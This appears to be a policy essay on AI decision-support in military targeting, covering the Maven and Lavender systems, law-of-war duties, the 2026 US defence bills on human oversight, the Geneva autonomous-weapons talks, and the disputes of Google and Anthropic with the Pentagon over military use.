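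However, governments can agree that a rule applies without agreeing on what it requires. Sari and Evans call the law "technology-agnostic", but they show that it leaves the required level of certainty open. Attackers need to be reasonably certain about a target, but nobody has agreed whether a high level of certainty means a score of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98. Whoever sets a detector's threshold has to choose a number for thousands of targets at once, which an analyst working by eye never had to do. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* (2025) argues that AI is making the law of targeting more mechanical, and a fixed threshold seems a good example.

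Defenders can reply that governments could settle such questions by publishing their own legal positions, without a new treaty. Sari and Evans recommend that Britain do this. They also found that the British defence ministry's main guidance on military AI has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law. Existing law could probably answer many of these questions, but at least one careful US ally, Britain, has yet to work out its answers.

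### Whether approval counts as judgment

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said during the Iran war that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop. In a BBC interview republished by MyJoyOnline, Louis Mosley, who heads Palantir's business in Britain and Europe, called Maven a support tool and said responsibility for using its output must stay with the military. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz said that American policy, domestic law and treaty obligations already require human responsibility for the use of force.

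The moral idea behind this is much older than AI. In *Just War Theory in a Changing World Order*, Stimson (2026) writes that soldiers remain moral agents when they act under orders. If a general's order doesn't remove a soldier's responsibility, a computer's recommendation presumably doesn't either.

The law has always looked to the people who use equipment such as radar, which weakens the objection in a Responsible Statecraft opinion piece that a machine now determines who dies and no court can summon it. *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) raises the harder problem of whether the programmer, the procurement officer, the operator, the commander or a superior should answer. Holding the commander responsible is a clear solution, but it may blame someone who had little chance of finding the fault. The Pentagon, citing operational security, would not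 tell the BBC who would answer for a mistake involving Maven. When the BBC asked about officers under pressure to rubber-stamp Maven's output, Mosley said that was a question for Palantir's military customers.

It is also doubtful whether approving a target counts as judgment when software has selected what the officer sees. Defenders of existing law can fairly say that commanders have always chosen from what other people gave them. A general in an earlier war worked from folders that junior analysts had compiled, and nobody thought the analysts had made the decision. But the general could ask an analyst why a folder left out a clinic, and the analyst's mistake usually affected only a few folders. A model can repeat the same mistake across a whole region, and it may be impossible to find out why.

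In the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026), Megan Ezekannagha, a National Guard artillery officer and law student, thinks armies can use Maven lawfully, but that operators must at least be able to change or override the fire commands a system generates. Otherwise, in Ezekannagha's view, the system is effectively making the legal judgment, even though a person formally authorises the strike. This is a sensible requirement for the controls, but an officer who can reject a command may still have no basis for doing so.

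Sari and Evans therefore ask what reason the commander had to trust the output. The commander might understand how the system reached it, recheck the underlying intelligence, or rely on other people's testing. Attacking without any such reassurance would be "no better than flipping a coin", they write, and would breach the duty to verify the target. They admit that checking every output by hand would slow targeting back to human speed and make the system rather pointless. Relying on earlier tests avoids this problem, provided somebody tested the model on similar targets in similar terrain.

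Approval can therefore count as judgment when the officer can change the result and has either separate evidence or good grounds for trusting the software. A click on a ranked list doesn't show that these conditions were met. This partly supports the Pentagon's case, because existing law already forbids approval without judgment. But it may be hard to tell afterwards whether an officer exercised judgment, and a commander approving hundreds of targets a day may not have time to consider many of them carefully.

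### Fewer mistakes and better records

Ney expected Maven to help commanders identify civilians, and he argued that better military technology would probably improve compliance with the law. His best evidence on speed came from the battle for Mosul, where US commanders let lower-ranking officers approve more strikes. According to Ney, Pentagon studies found that this improved the protection of civilians, because officers who understood the local situation decided faster and the facts had less time to change before the strike. Critics had expected it to weaken that protection.

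Peter Dixon, a former Marine who founded a defence software company, made the argument at a 2019 meeting by asking whether more civilian casualties would result "from a lack of information or from information" (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2019). Information usually helps. But the Mosul officers had local knowledge that a detection model lacks, so their success is weak evidence about software.

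Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* finds that claims of greater accuracy "sit uneasily" with evidence from recent wars, including Gaza. Defenders can reply that any harm there came from Israel's permissive limits on civilian deaths, and that a stricter army would use the same software better. They may well be right, but then the benefit depends on an army's policy at least as much as on its software.

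An army that strikes more accurately can still make more mistakes in total if it strikes more often. Suppose mistakes fall from 4% of strikes to 2%, while strikes rise from 100 a day to 340. The army makes almost seven mistaken strikes a day instead of four. Mosley told the BBC that commanders' faster pace was a "consequence of the increased efficiency" that Maven brought, which suggests that they use at least some of the saved time to act faster. Defenders could answer that the army would have fought the same targets anyway, over a longer war. That depends on whether the software also adds targets that nobody would otherwise have attacked.

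The argument about records is simpler. A shared platform can log approvals that would otherwise be in scattered notes. Ezekannagha adds that Maven connects each fire mission to the later damage assessment, so planners can learn from it. However, CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War*, a 2018 report by an American research organisation, warned that AI could make targeting decisions more opaque. Both can be true, since a log may show that an officer approved the truck at 09:44 without showing why the model classified it as a launcher.

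These records are especially important under Ney's own account of the law. He objected when campaigners treated civilian deaths as evidence of a violation, because investigators also need to know whether the attackers intended to hit a military target. He was right that deaths alone don't prove an unlawful attack. But outside investigators can usually only count the dead and examine the site, while the army holds the evidence of what its officers knew and intended. A digital record therefore does little for accountability unless someone independent of the unit can read it.

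### Soldiers' lives and the race with rivals

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, uses missile defence to argue that delay is dangerous. If China launches a hypersonic missile, he said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’ on military AI* (2026), "you have 90 seconds to take it down". A person may react too slowly, and the delay would endanger the people in the missile's path.

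The Iran war shows how much is at stake. In *Statement from Adm. Brad Cooper before the House Committee on Armed Services* (2026), Cooper said that 13 American service members had died and that US and partner air defences had intercepted more than 6,000 attack drones and 1,500 ballistic missiles. He also said that every intercept saved a life. That can't be literally true, since some of the drones would have missed or hit empty buildings, but the defences surely saved many people. Finding launchers early could save more, and Cooper counted about 800 strikes on Iran's drone-launching units and storage.

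But many strikes are far less urgent than shooting down a missile. More than 1,450 of Cooper's 13,500 strikes were on weapons factories, and checking a factory again would rarely put a soldier in danger. Ezekannagha notes that the law already allows for this difference, because less checking is feasible when an army is returning artillery fire than when it plans an attack in advance. Defenders might answer that an analyst who spends an hour on a factory can't spend it looking for launchers. This is a real drawback, but hiring more analysts would also solve it.

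The argument about rivals is broader. In the Department of War's (2026) January memo on AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called military AI a race in which "speed wins". He wanted the military to be using the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and he wanted monthly reports on how fast projects were deploying AI. The moral premise has some force, because a country that loses a war may be unable to protect its own people. The factual premise is less certain, because outsiders can't tell how well China's targeting software works. If a rival rushes unreliable software into use, a country that matches its pace could also waste missiles on misidentified targets such as farm lorries.

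Hegseth's version of the case also conflicts with Ney's. Ney opposed hasty new international standards, but he wanted states to use "rigorous review processes" instead. Hegseth's memo lists test and evaluation among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he says the department now treats such barriers as operational risks. If new rules are unnecessary because the Pentagon tests its systems well, cutting back the tests removes much of the case against new rules.

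Hegseth could reply that some tests are slow paperwork and that feedback from operators finds faults faster. This is reasonable for software that schedules repairs, but the first sign of a fault in a target detector may be a strike on the wrong truck.

### Whether detailed rules age too fast

Michael also doubts that anyone can write detailed limits in advance. When the AI company Anthropic offered him exceptions to its terms for missile defence and then for drone swarms, he rejected the whole approach. He said he couldn't predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years, according to Fine Day Radio's *Pentagon Tech Chief Reveals Clash with AI Company Over Autonomous Weapons*. His complaint was about a supplier's contract, but it applies equally to detailed regulation. For example, a 2017 rule on Maven's detectors for drone video would not have covered the language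 models it now uses to summarise intelligence.

Officials can avoid much of this problem by regulating what people do with the software. A rule that officers must record one fact that didn't come from the detector would have made sense in 2017 and still would today. Directive 3000.09 has lasted since 2012 partly because it defines weapons by what they do rather than how their code works. Defenders would rightly point out that the directive has also produced long arguments about what it covers, but a duty to train operators or keep a record is specific without depending much on the type of software.

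Broad standards have a weakness too, because governments can stretch them. Modirzadeh (2025) studied how American and allied military lawyers are preparing for a large war against an opponent such as China. The lawyers want to preserve the law of armed conflict on terms they consider feasible in such a war. Their concern is legitimate, because a rule that no army can follow won't protect anyone. But flexible terms would also let armies check targets less when they arrive fastest, which is also when armies are likely to rely most on software.

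### Could the law require the use of AI?

The duty to take feasible precautions could also require armies to use AI. Wolf (2025) argues in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* that the duty covers the choice of method as well as the final check of a target. In Wolf's account, a precaution is feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage. Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why AI must mistake civilians for targets more often than people do. On this reasoning, an army would have to use a method that uses AI if it led to fewer such mistakes with little extra military disadvantage.

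Suppose a team reviewing 1,000 proposed targets wrongly approves 40, but only 15 when software also searches for signs of civilian use. If the software takes 30 seconds per target, about eight hours of checking prevents 25 mistaken strikes. A commander who had the software and refused to use it could hardly claim to have done everything feasible.

Ezekannagha makes a similar argument from the duty to assess available information in good faith. The law doesn't require any particular technology, but once an army has fielded a system that reduces uncertainty, an officer who ignores it or never learned to use it may fall short of that duty. What is feasible has always depended on an army's resources, so the fact that this would hold rich armies to a higher standard is not a strong objection.

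The argument's main weakness is that it depends on Maven reducing mistaken strikes, which no public test shows. Human analysts did better than the software in the comparison made public in 2024. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*, written after a deadly attack on an Iranian school, argues that an army using AI to choose targets must also take precautions to ensure that the system is accurate and reliable. A duty to use AI would therefore include a duty to test it, which is hard to reconcile with treating tests as obstacles.

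Such a duty would cover software that checks for a clinic or a school bus near a proposed target, but not software that finds more targets, because extra strikes are not a precaution. An army could comply by letting people propose every target and using AI only to raise doubts. If tests showed that analysts made fewer mistakes without the software in a crowded city, the duty could require a commander to switch it off there.

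## The case for binding limits in law and treaty

A commander who keeps using unreliable software in a crowded city may breach the duty of precaution, but usually only the commander's own government can investigate. People who want binding limits doubt that governments will investigate reliably in wartime, though they disagree about what the limits should be.

Regulators accept that armies will use AI to find targets but want enforceable conditions on its use, such as realistic tests and a record of each decision. Several US senators hold this view, as does the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington. Its *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) calls for robust guardrails in the annual defence bill. Abolitionists, who include campaign groups and some philosophers and lawyers, want governments to ban certain uses however well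 the software performs. They object most to machines nominating people for attack.

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross asked states to ban some autonomous weapons and limit the rest. The ban would cover weapons whose effects their users can't adequately predict and weapons that attack people. The others should attack only objects that are military by nature, operate for a limited time in a limited area, stay away from civilians, and leave a person able to intervene. Under these rules an army could send an autonomous drone to find and attack rocket launchers in an empty desert but not in a village, and it couldn't use one to hunt for fighters on foot. The committee has not asked for a similar ban on decision-support software, which it thinks should help people make legal judgments but not make the judgments for them.

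Most treaty proposals leave out the practice that abolitionists find most troubling, the use of software to nominate people as targets. Stop Killer Robots, the main international campaign, wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but Israel's Lavender system isn't one if an officer approves each name. A ban on nomination would need its own definition. The Israeli army calls Lavender a database, but so is a list of Hamas commanders whom analysts have already identified, and few people would want to outlaw that. A workable ban would probably have to cover software that infers from people's behaviour that they are fighters, but exempt software that looks up people analysts have already identified.

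### Dignity

In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, argued to the Human Rights Council that only a human being should decide to kill another, because a machine doesn't understand what a life is worth and can't show mercy. This argument from dignity applies fairly directly to the kind of scoring that officers described in Gaza, where a man could be put on a list because he resembled other people on it, and nobody considered him until an officer looked at his name.

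Critics reply that killing in war has rarely been dignified. Artillery crews firing from 20 kilometres away show no particular respect for the people they hit, and most people would rather survive a machine's decision than die because of a human's. If software made fewer mistakes than analysts, a ban would protect dignity but lead to more civilian deaths. This is a good argument against a blanket ban on autonomy, but nobody has shown that software for scoring people makes fewer mistakes than analysts.

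Abolitionists have a harder time answering the objection that humans also choose targets by profile. In Pakistan and Yemen, the United States carried out "signature strikes" on people whose names it didn't know but whose behavior fit human analysts' profiles of militants. If the wrong lies in killing people for fitting a profile, it shouldn't matter much whether an analyst or a model wrote it, and banning the machine version would leave the practice in place. A ban would still limit the scale, since no team of analysts could have scored almost everyone in Gaza.

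### The duty to assess each target

Abolitionists also argue from existing law. A rocket launcher remains a military objective even when it is not in use, but a person's legal status can change in seconds. Fighters gain protection from attack if they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. Civilians who join the fighting lose protection only while they take part. If there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, the First Additional Protocol requires attackers to treat them as one. A score that software calculated from phone records can't show that the person has surrendered since.

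A threshold also replaces many separate judgments with one. Suppose 1,000 people score above the threshold and 100 of them are civilians. An officer who relies on the score alone knows only that one in ten people on the list is a civilian. The duty to verify applies to each person targeted, and the officer does not know whether any particular person is a civilian.

Defenders of AI targeting answer that the law has never required an army to study each enemy soldier. Gunners may shell a trench full of uniformed troops without finding out who they are. Defenders add that after a machine nominates a person as a target, an analyst can still assess that person as carefully as the law demands. Both points are correct. Because assessment can follow nomination, the duty to assess doesn't rule out machine nomination in principle, but it does forbid attacking on the nomination alone, which is a reason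 to make the analyst's check compulsory.

Abolitionists don't expect such a check to last. According to the Israeli officers, the army stopped requiring a review of the intelligence behind each Lavender name about two weeks into the war. A commander who is short of targets can weaken a review requirement by shortening the reviews, and a flat prohibition leaves less room for that kind of partial compliance. But outsiders would struggle to police a prohibition. Inspectors can find a landmine, but they can't tell from a bomb crater whether an analyst or a model first suggested the house.

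### Gaps in accountability

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody can fairly answer for a wrongful killing by a fully autonomous weapon. The programmer didn't choose the target, the commander couldn't predict the choice, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that armies shouldn't use such weapons, because fighting justly requires somebody to be answerable for each death.

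With decision-support software, an officer always approves the strike, so the accountability gap is narrower. But if the truck in the orchard turns out to belong to a farm, the officer can point to the analyst, who trusted the detector, and the developers can say they never tested it on irrigation pipes. Each of them may have behaved reasonably, so perhaps nobody is punished.

Mistaken strikes also go unprosecuted when no AI is involved. In October 2015 an American gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people, after its crew mistook the hospital for another building. The US military disciplined 16 people and prosecuted none, because it found that they hadn't meant to strike a hospital. Software can add people to the chain of decisions and make the error harder to trace, but banning it wouldn't have changed the result in Kunduz.

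Lawmakers can also narrow the accountability gap by requiring armies to name a responsible officer beforehand, which would help investigators and the families of the dead. Accountability is therefore a better argument for regulation than for prohibition, and so is the duty to assess each target. Only the argument from dignity would still support a ban if the software were accurate, the checks were real and somebody answered for mistakes.

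### The Senate committee's text

Advocates of binding limits had their greatest success in June 2026, when the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027. This annual law sets much of the Pentagon's policy, and Congress nearly always passes it. The committee approved the bill 18 to 9 (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The draft, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), has separate sections on autonomous weapons policy, prohibited uses of AI and human oversight of force.

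The bill would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). That would give the force of law to a phrase that Directive 3000.09 leaves undefined. The committee also tried to spell out what the phrase requires, which the Arms Control Association lists as supervision by human operators, a way to intervene or terminate, fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, and enough monitoring data for the people in charge.

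In the orchard, these rules would require somebody to watch a drone after it sets off towards the truck and be able to turn it away if a school bus pulls up. They add less for an artillery strike arranged through the Maven Smart System, because an officer can already cancel the fire mission until the gun fires, and nobody can recall the shell after that.

Exceptions could weaken the rules considerably. The committee took substantial parts of its text from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. Kelly's bill requires supervision, termination and manual control only "when appropriate given system design", and all of its design rules apply only "to the maximum extent practicable". These exceptions make sense because many homing missiles already in service have no radio link, but they also let a manufacturer largely avoid the requirements by leaving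 out the link. If the final law keeps those words, the Pentagon could comply while buying drones that operators cannot recall.

O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that Kelly's provision would effectively override President Trump's June order to update the directive, by keeping people in the kill chain. That claim seems too strong. A statute would stop Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth from deleting the requirement for "appropriate" human judgment, but "appropriate" could still mean very little judgment for some weapons.

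The record-keeping rule is more concrete. The committee's text covers data and logic, and Kelly's bill adds the actions of human operators, in enough detail for a later review. The log would show, for example, that an officer approved the truck as a target 11 seconds after opening the file, which is useful evidence even without the officer's reasons.

The committee would write the directive's existing review of autonomous weapons into law and make the Pentagon's operational testing office, which faces deep budget cuts, responsible for ensuring that systems work against enemies who adapt. Kelly's version of the testing rules goes further. The office would have to certify any weapon that attacks without supervision, have an independent team try to fool it, and repeat the tests after every significant software update. Within 18 months it would also publish standards for testing how well people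 and machines perform together. These would fill a gap, because a detector's accuracy is a poor guide to what tired officers do with its output. But certification would apply only to weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves, so Maven wouldn't need it.

The incident repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Kelly modelled it on aviation, where pilots report mistakes so that others can avoid them. His bill would include cases in which AI selected a target contrary to the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody attacked it. An analyst who rejected the farm lorry could then file a report, and developers might learn about the irrigation pipes before another unit fired on a similar target.

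However, the Pentagon would have to decide which errors count as incidents, because a single detector could overwhelm the repository with reports if every false alarm counted. Kelly also proposes that the Pentagon brief Congress on the results in secret twice a year, so the public would probably see little of them.

The committee's clearest prohibition would bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The text doesn't stop AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand wanted to ban. Software could therefore still recommend which missile silos to strike and how soon, provided that a person gave the order. Another clause forbids using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals, but only those in the United States. It would not protect someone in Gaza or Iran whom an American system scored from phone records.

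The bill also promotes military AI. It urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, and the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary says it permits a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. This support probably helped the rules win acceptance from the committee's Republican majority.

### The bills compared

The committee mostly followed the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill's stated purposes include maximising autonomy as well as reviewing it. The Office of Senator Coons' *RAIDA One Pager* (2026) says operators must be able to monitor any deployed AI system, notice unintended behaviour and switch it off. Oversight would be stricter for the riskier of two classes of system.

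Coons and Reed also treat some of this control as temporary. According to Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026), human oversight and a manual override would apply "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold". The abolitionists' dignity argument rules this out, because it requires a person to decide however good the machine becomes. Regulators can accept it, but they need to define "reliable". A detector's reliability depends so much on where an army uses it that one threshold for all places could remove the officer's override where it is most useful.

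Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* deals most directly with software like Maven. It classes AI that supports lethal targeting as "high-consequence", a category that explicitly includes combining intelligence and recommending targets. Before the Pentagon used such software in an operation, an official at least as senior as an under secretary would have to confirm in writing that it had passed realistic tests and a legal review, that staff had documented its known faults, and that it kept adequate logs. Congress would normally get 15 days' notice, including the names of the people accountable. Those people would need the "practical ability" to pause or override the software, which is a better standard than requiring an override control that they may not have time to use.

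Gillibrand's bill has weaknesses too. The under secretary for research and engineering would be senior enough to approve Maven, but also oversees the office that runs it. The approval rule is written for software about to enter service, so it is unclear how it would apply to a platform that more than 100,000 people already use.

Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* also mentions AI that generates, ranks or recommends targets, but only in autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon systems. This reopens the argument about whether mapping software counts as part of a weapon. The bill would make a designated commander accountable for each attack, or class of attacks, however much AI contributed. It defines that commander as the highest-ranking officer with authority over the system. In a campaign like the one against Iran, this might be a general who couldn't personally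 examine each day's targets.

A less noticed part of Schiff's bill could matter more. It would tie weapons to the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles as they stood on 1 January 2025, so Hegseth couldn't loosen the legal standard by rewriting the principles. It would also forbid an uncrewed weapon that loses its radio link from choosing new targets. A Ukrainian-style drone could still follow a tank its pilot had already selected, but it couldn't search for another.

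In July, after the committee had voted, two House Democrats and a Republican introduced a shorter bill, described in *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026). It would forbid any AI-enabled weapon to carry out an intentionally lethal strike without meaningful human oversight "or" a person in the loop. Because of the "or", a person watching several drones at once might be enough. The bill would exempt missile defence (Axios, *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*, 2026), which is the Pentagon's favourite example of a decision too fast for people.

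| Bill | Does it cover software that only recommends targets? | Rule on human control | Notable check or exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coons and Reed | Yes, operators must be able to switch it off | Oversight and override until the system is reliable enough | Two levels of risk |
| Kelly | Probably, for records, training and incident reports | Operators can supervise and stop the system where its design allows | Testing office certifies weapons that attack unsupervised |
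| Gillibrand | Yes, explicitly | Named people can in practice pause or override it | Senior written approval and notice to Congress |
| Schiff | Only as part of a weapon system | A designated commander controls the use of force | Fixes the 2020 principles as they stood in January 2025 |
| Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs | Probably not | Meaningful oversight or a person in the loop | Missile defence exempt |

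### From the committee to the negotiated bill

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) compare the House and Senate committees' drafts in *The NDAA* and find the Senate's far more detailed. The House draft would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require it to preserve human command responsibility, with procedures for identifying who authorises, supervises and stops each use of force. It would leave most of the policy's content to Hegseth.

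The House draft is vaguer than the Senate's, but it may apply more clearly to Maven. It was meant to extend the limits on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection because of concerns about AI that generates target lists, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The House Armed Services Committee also proposed a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Combining the House's scope with the Senate's specific duties would have given regulators most of what they wanted.

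Basumallik and colleagues also point out that the Senate draft does not mention the directive's waiver for urgent military need, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon could still use the waiver to skip the senior review. They suggest that Congress could let detailed rules expire after a year or two unless it renews them. This would partly meet the objection that rules on AI go out of date, but it would also give opponents a regular chance to let the rules lapse.

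The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to POGO (2026), a group that monitors government spending and conduct. A Senate vote to bring the committee's bill to the floor failed 50 to 46, so the committee's text became the likely basis for talks with the House. In late October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include guardrails.

The negotiated bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. It has provisions on the testing office's deputy directors and annual reports, and on an alternative route for testing some programmes. It is unclear how much of the Senate's language on autonomous weapons and human oversight survived, or what happened to the House's wording on target selection. This matters because under the Senate's version Congress would set a minimum standard that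 Hegseth couldn't lower, while under the House's he would mostly write the rules himself.

Earlier defence acts already require the Pentagon to make a few disclosures. It must brief Congress within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and give notice within 30 days whenever it waives the directive. None of these duties requires anyone to check a target.

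The act for fiscal 2026 goes a little further. It requires the Pentagon to develop a common way of assessing its AI models, including whether they comply with ethical principles, and to assess every major system by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues explain that a system counts as major if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, a threshold Maven easily passes. This is probably the nearest thing to a binding review of Maven now in American law. But Congress set no minimum level of performance and didn't specify what should happen to a system that does badly.

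### The Geneva talks

An American law would bind only American forces. Governments have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs. Its members banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them widely, and campaigners often cite that ban as a model. But the members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a text.

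On 21 November 2026, governments agreed in Geneva to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draw up a text, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. In 2023, the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross had asked for a treaty to be finished by the end of 2026. The Geneva decision is a real advance on open-ended discussion, but it falls well short of that request.

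Most governments would probably move faster on binding limits. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons that set up further talks in New York, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. The supporters could write a treaty without the major military powers, as governments did with landmines in 1997. That treaty led many armies to destroy their stocks and put some pressure even on countries that never joined. But the United States, Russia and China stayed out, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to leave because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons could have the same problem, since the countries that feel most threatened are also the most interested in the weapons.

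Maven and other decision-support systems appear to fall outside the mandate of the talks, which covers lethal autonomous weapons. The drafts that experts discussed in 2025 describe these as systems that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention. Software that only nominates targets doesn't fit that description if an officer approves each strike. The rules could still affect Maven indirectly, for example by defining how much a person must do before an approval counts as human intervention. A two-second click might then be too little to keep a system out of the category. Abolitionists who want to stop machines from nominating people would need a wider mandate, which any government in the talks could block.

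## Whether AI suppliers may limit military use

A company that sells AI to an army can set limits on its use in the next contract, while laws and treaties take years to write. Google and Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, both came into conflict with the Pentagon over military use of their AI, and Maven was involved each time. Google left Maven in 2018 because its staff objected to the work itself. Anthropic was willing to support military operations, but in 2026 it refused to drop two restrictions and the Pentagon shut it out.

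### Google's withdrawal

Google's Maven contract was worth about $9 million, a tiny sum for the company. Google described its work on the drone-video software as non-offensive. In early 2018 employees learned of the project, and thousands signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google should not be in the business of war. About a dozen employees resigned. In June the company told staff it would let the contract expire in 2019.

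A few days later Pichai published a set of AI principles. They ruled out weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". This may not have excluded Maven as it was then. Software that labels trucks in a video has many uses, and Google could have argued that its principal purpose was intelligence. The protesters worried about where such software would lead, and they were right, since the military later used Maven's detections in targeting.

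In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would comply with its AI principles. But in February 2025 it deleted the principles' list of uses it would not pursue, which had included weapons. Two senior Google executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. Five months later Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million.

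Maven continued after Google's refusal because Palantir, Amazon, Microsoft and others carried on with the work. The refusal kept some very good engineers away from the project for a few years, and it probably encouraged the Pentagon to write down its own ethical principles, which its advisers began drafting soon afterwards. It changed Google more than Maven, but it still had a point. A doctor can reasonably refuse to take part in an execution even if another doctor will step in, and some of Google's staff saw their position in much the same way.

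### The argument on each side

Almost everyone agrees that a company may decline to sell to an army, and that an army may choose another supplier. The dispute is about whether a company may attach conditions to a sale.

Suppliers can have two reasons for restricting military use of a model. They may think a use is unsafe, as when a crane maker sets a maximum load. The people who trained a model usually know more than military commanders about how it fails, and a sensible customer would want their advice. Suppliers may also think a use is wrong even if the model does it well. Engineers have no special expertise on that moral question. They may be right that a state shouldn't let machines choose whom to kill, but building the machine doesn't give their opinion more weight than a voter's.

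The government's side argues that voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but both have little control over a software company's terms of service. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, who wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Private limits may also have results that critics of military AI dislike. In 2022 Elon Musk declined to switch on Starlink satellite coverage near Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet. Many people who admire Anthropic's limits disliked that decision, although in both cases a private company decided how its technology could be used in a war.

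Defenders of suppliers' limits reply that a condition agreed in advance differs from a veto in the middle of a battle, because the customer knows what it is buying and can go elsewhere. They add that "lawful" permits a lot when lawmakers have not yet regulated a technology. The government can fairly answer that Congress should then pass a law. This is the better answer in principle, but in December 2026 Congress had still not finished the bills that would do so, and the armed forces were already using the software.

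Both worries are more serious because there are so few leading AI companies. If all of them refused the same use, they would in effect be making defence policy that nobody had voted for. If the government can punish one of them severely for refusing, the others have a strong reason not to ask for limits.

### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

Claude reached the Pentagon's classified systems largely through Palantir. In November 2024 Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced that they would offer it to American intelligence and defence agencies. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, covers much of the later history and lists facts that, with a few exceptions, neither side disputed.

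From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work. Its terms were looser than the commercial ones and allowed, for example, the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". As written, they didn't prohibit Maven's ordinary use, in which a person approves each target. The Pentagon seems to have been content with these terms for some time. It gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and until the negotiations over the limits the company had heard only praise from its government customers.

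The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general platform for AI tools. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

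Under this clause, the government's own rules determine what the software may do. Those rules are fairly permissive for autonomous weapons, since no American statute bans such weapons and Directive 3000.09 is a policy that Hegseth can rewrite. A use that broke the directive might still count as lawful. One advantage of the clause over a supplier's list is that it changes with the law. If Congress required a person to approve every strike, the contract would immediately forbid using the software for strikes without that approval, with no new negotiation.

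Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave mainly technical reasons for the company's limits in his emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. He wrote that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. But the company had moral reasons too. It said giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", and in a public essay that January Amodei argued for hard limits on the abuse of AI within democracies.

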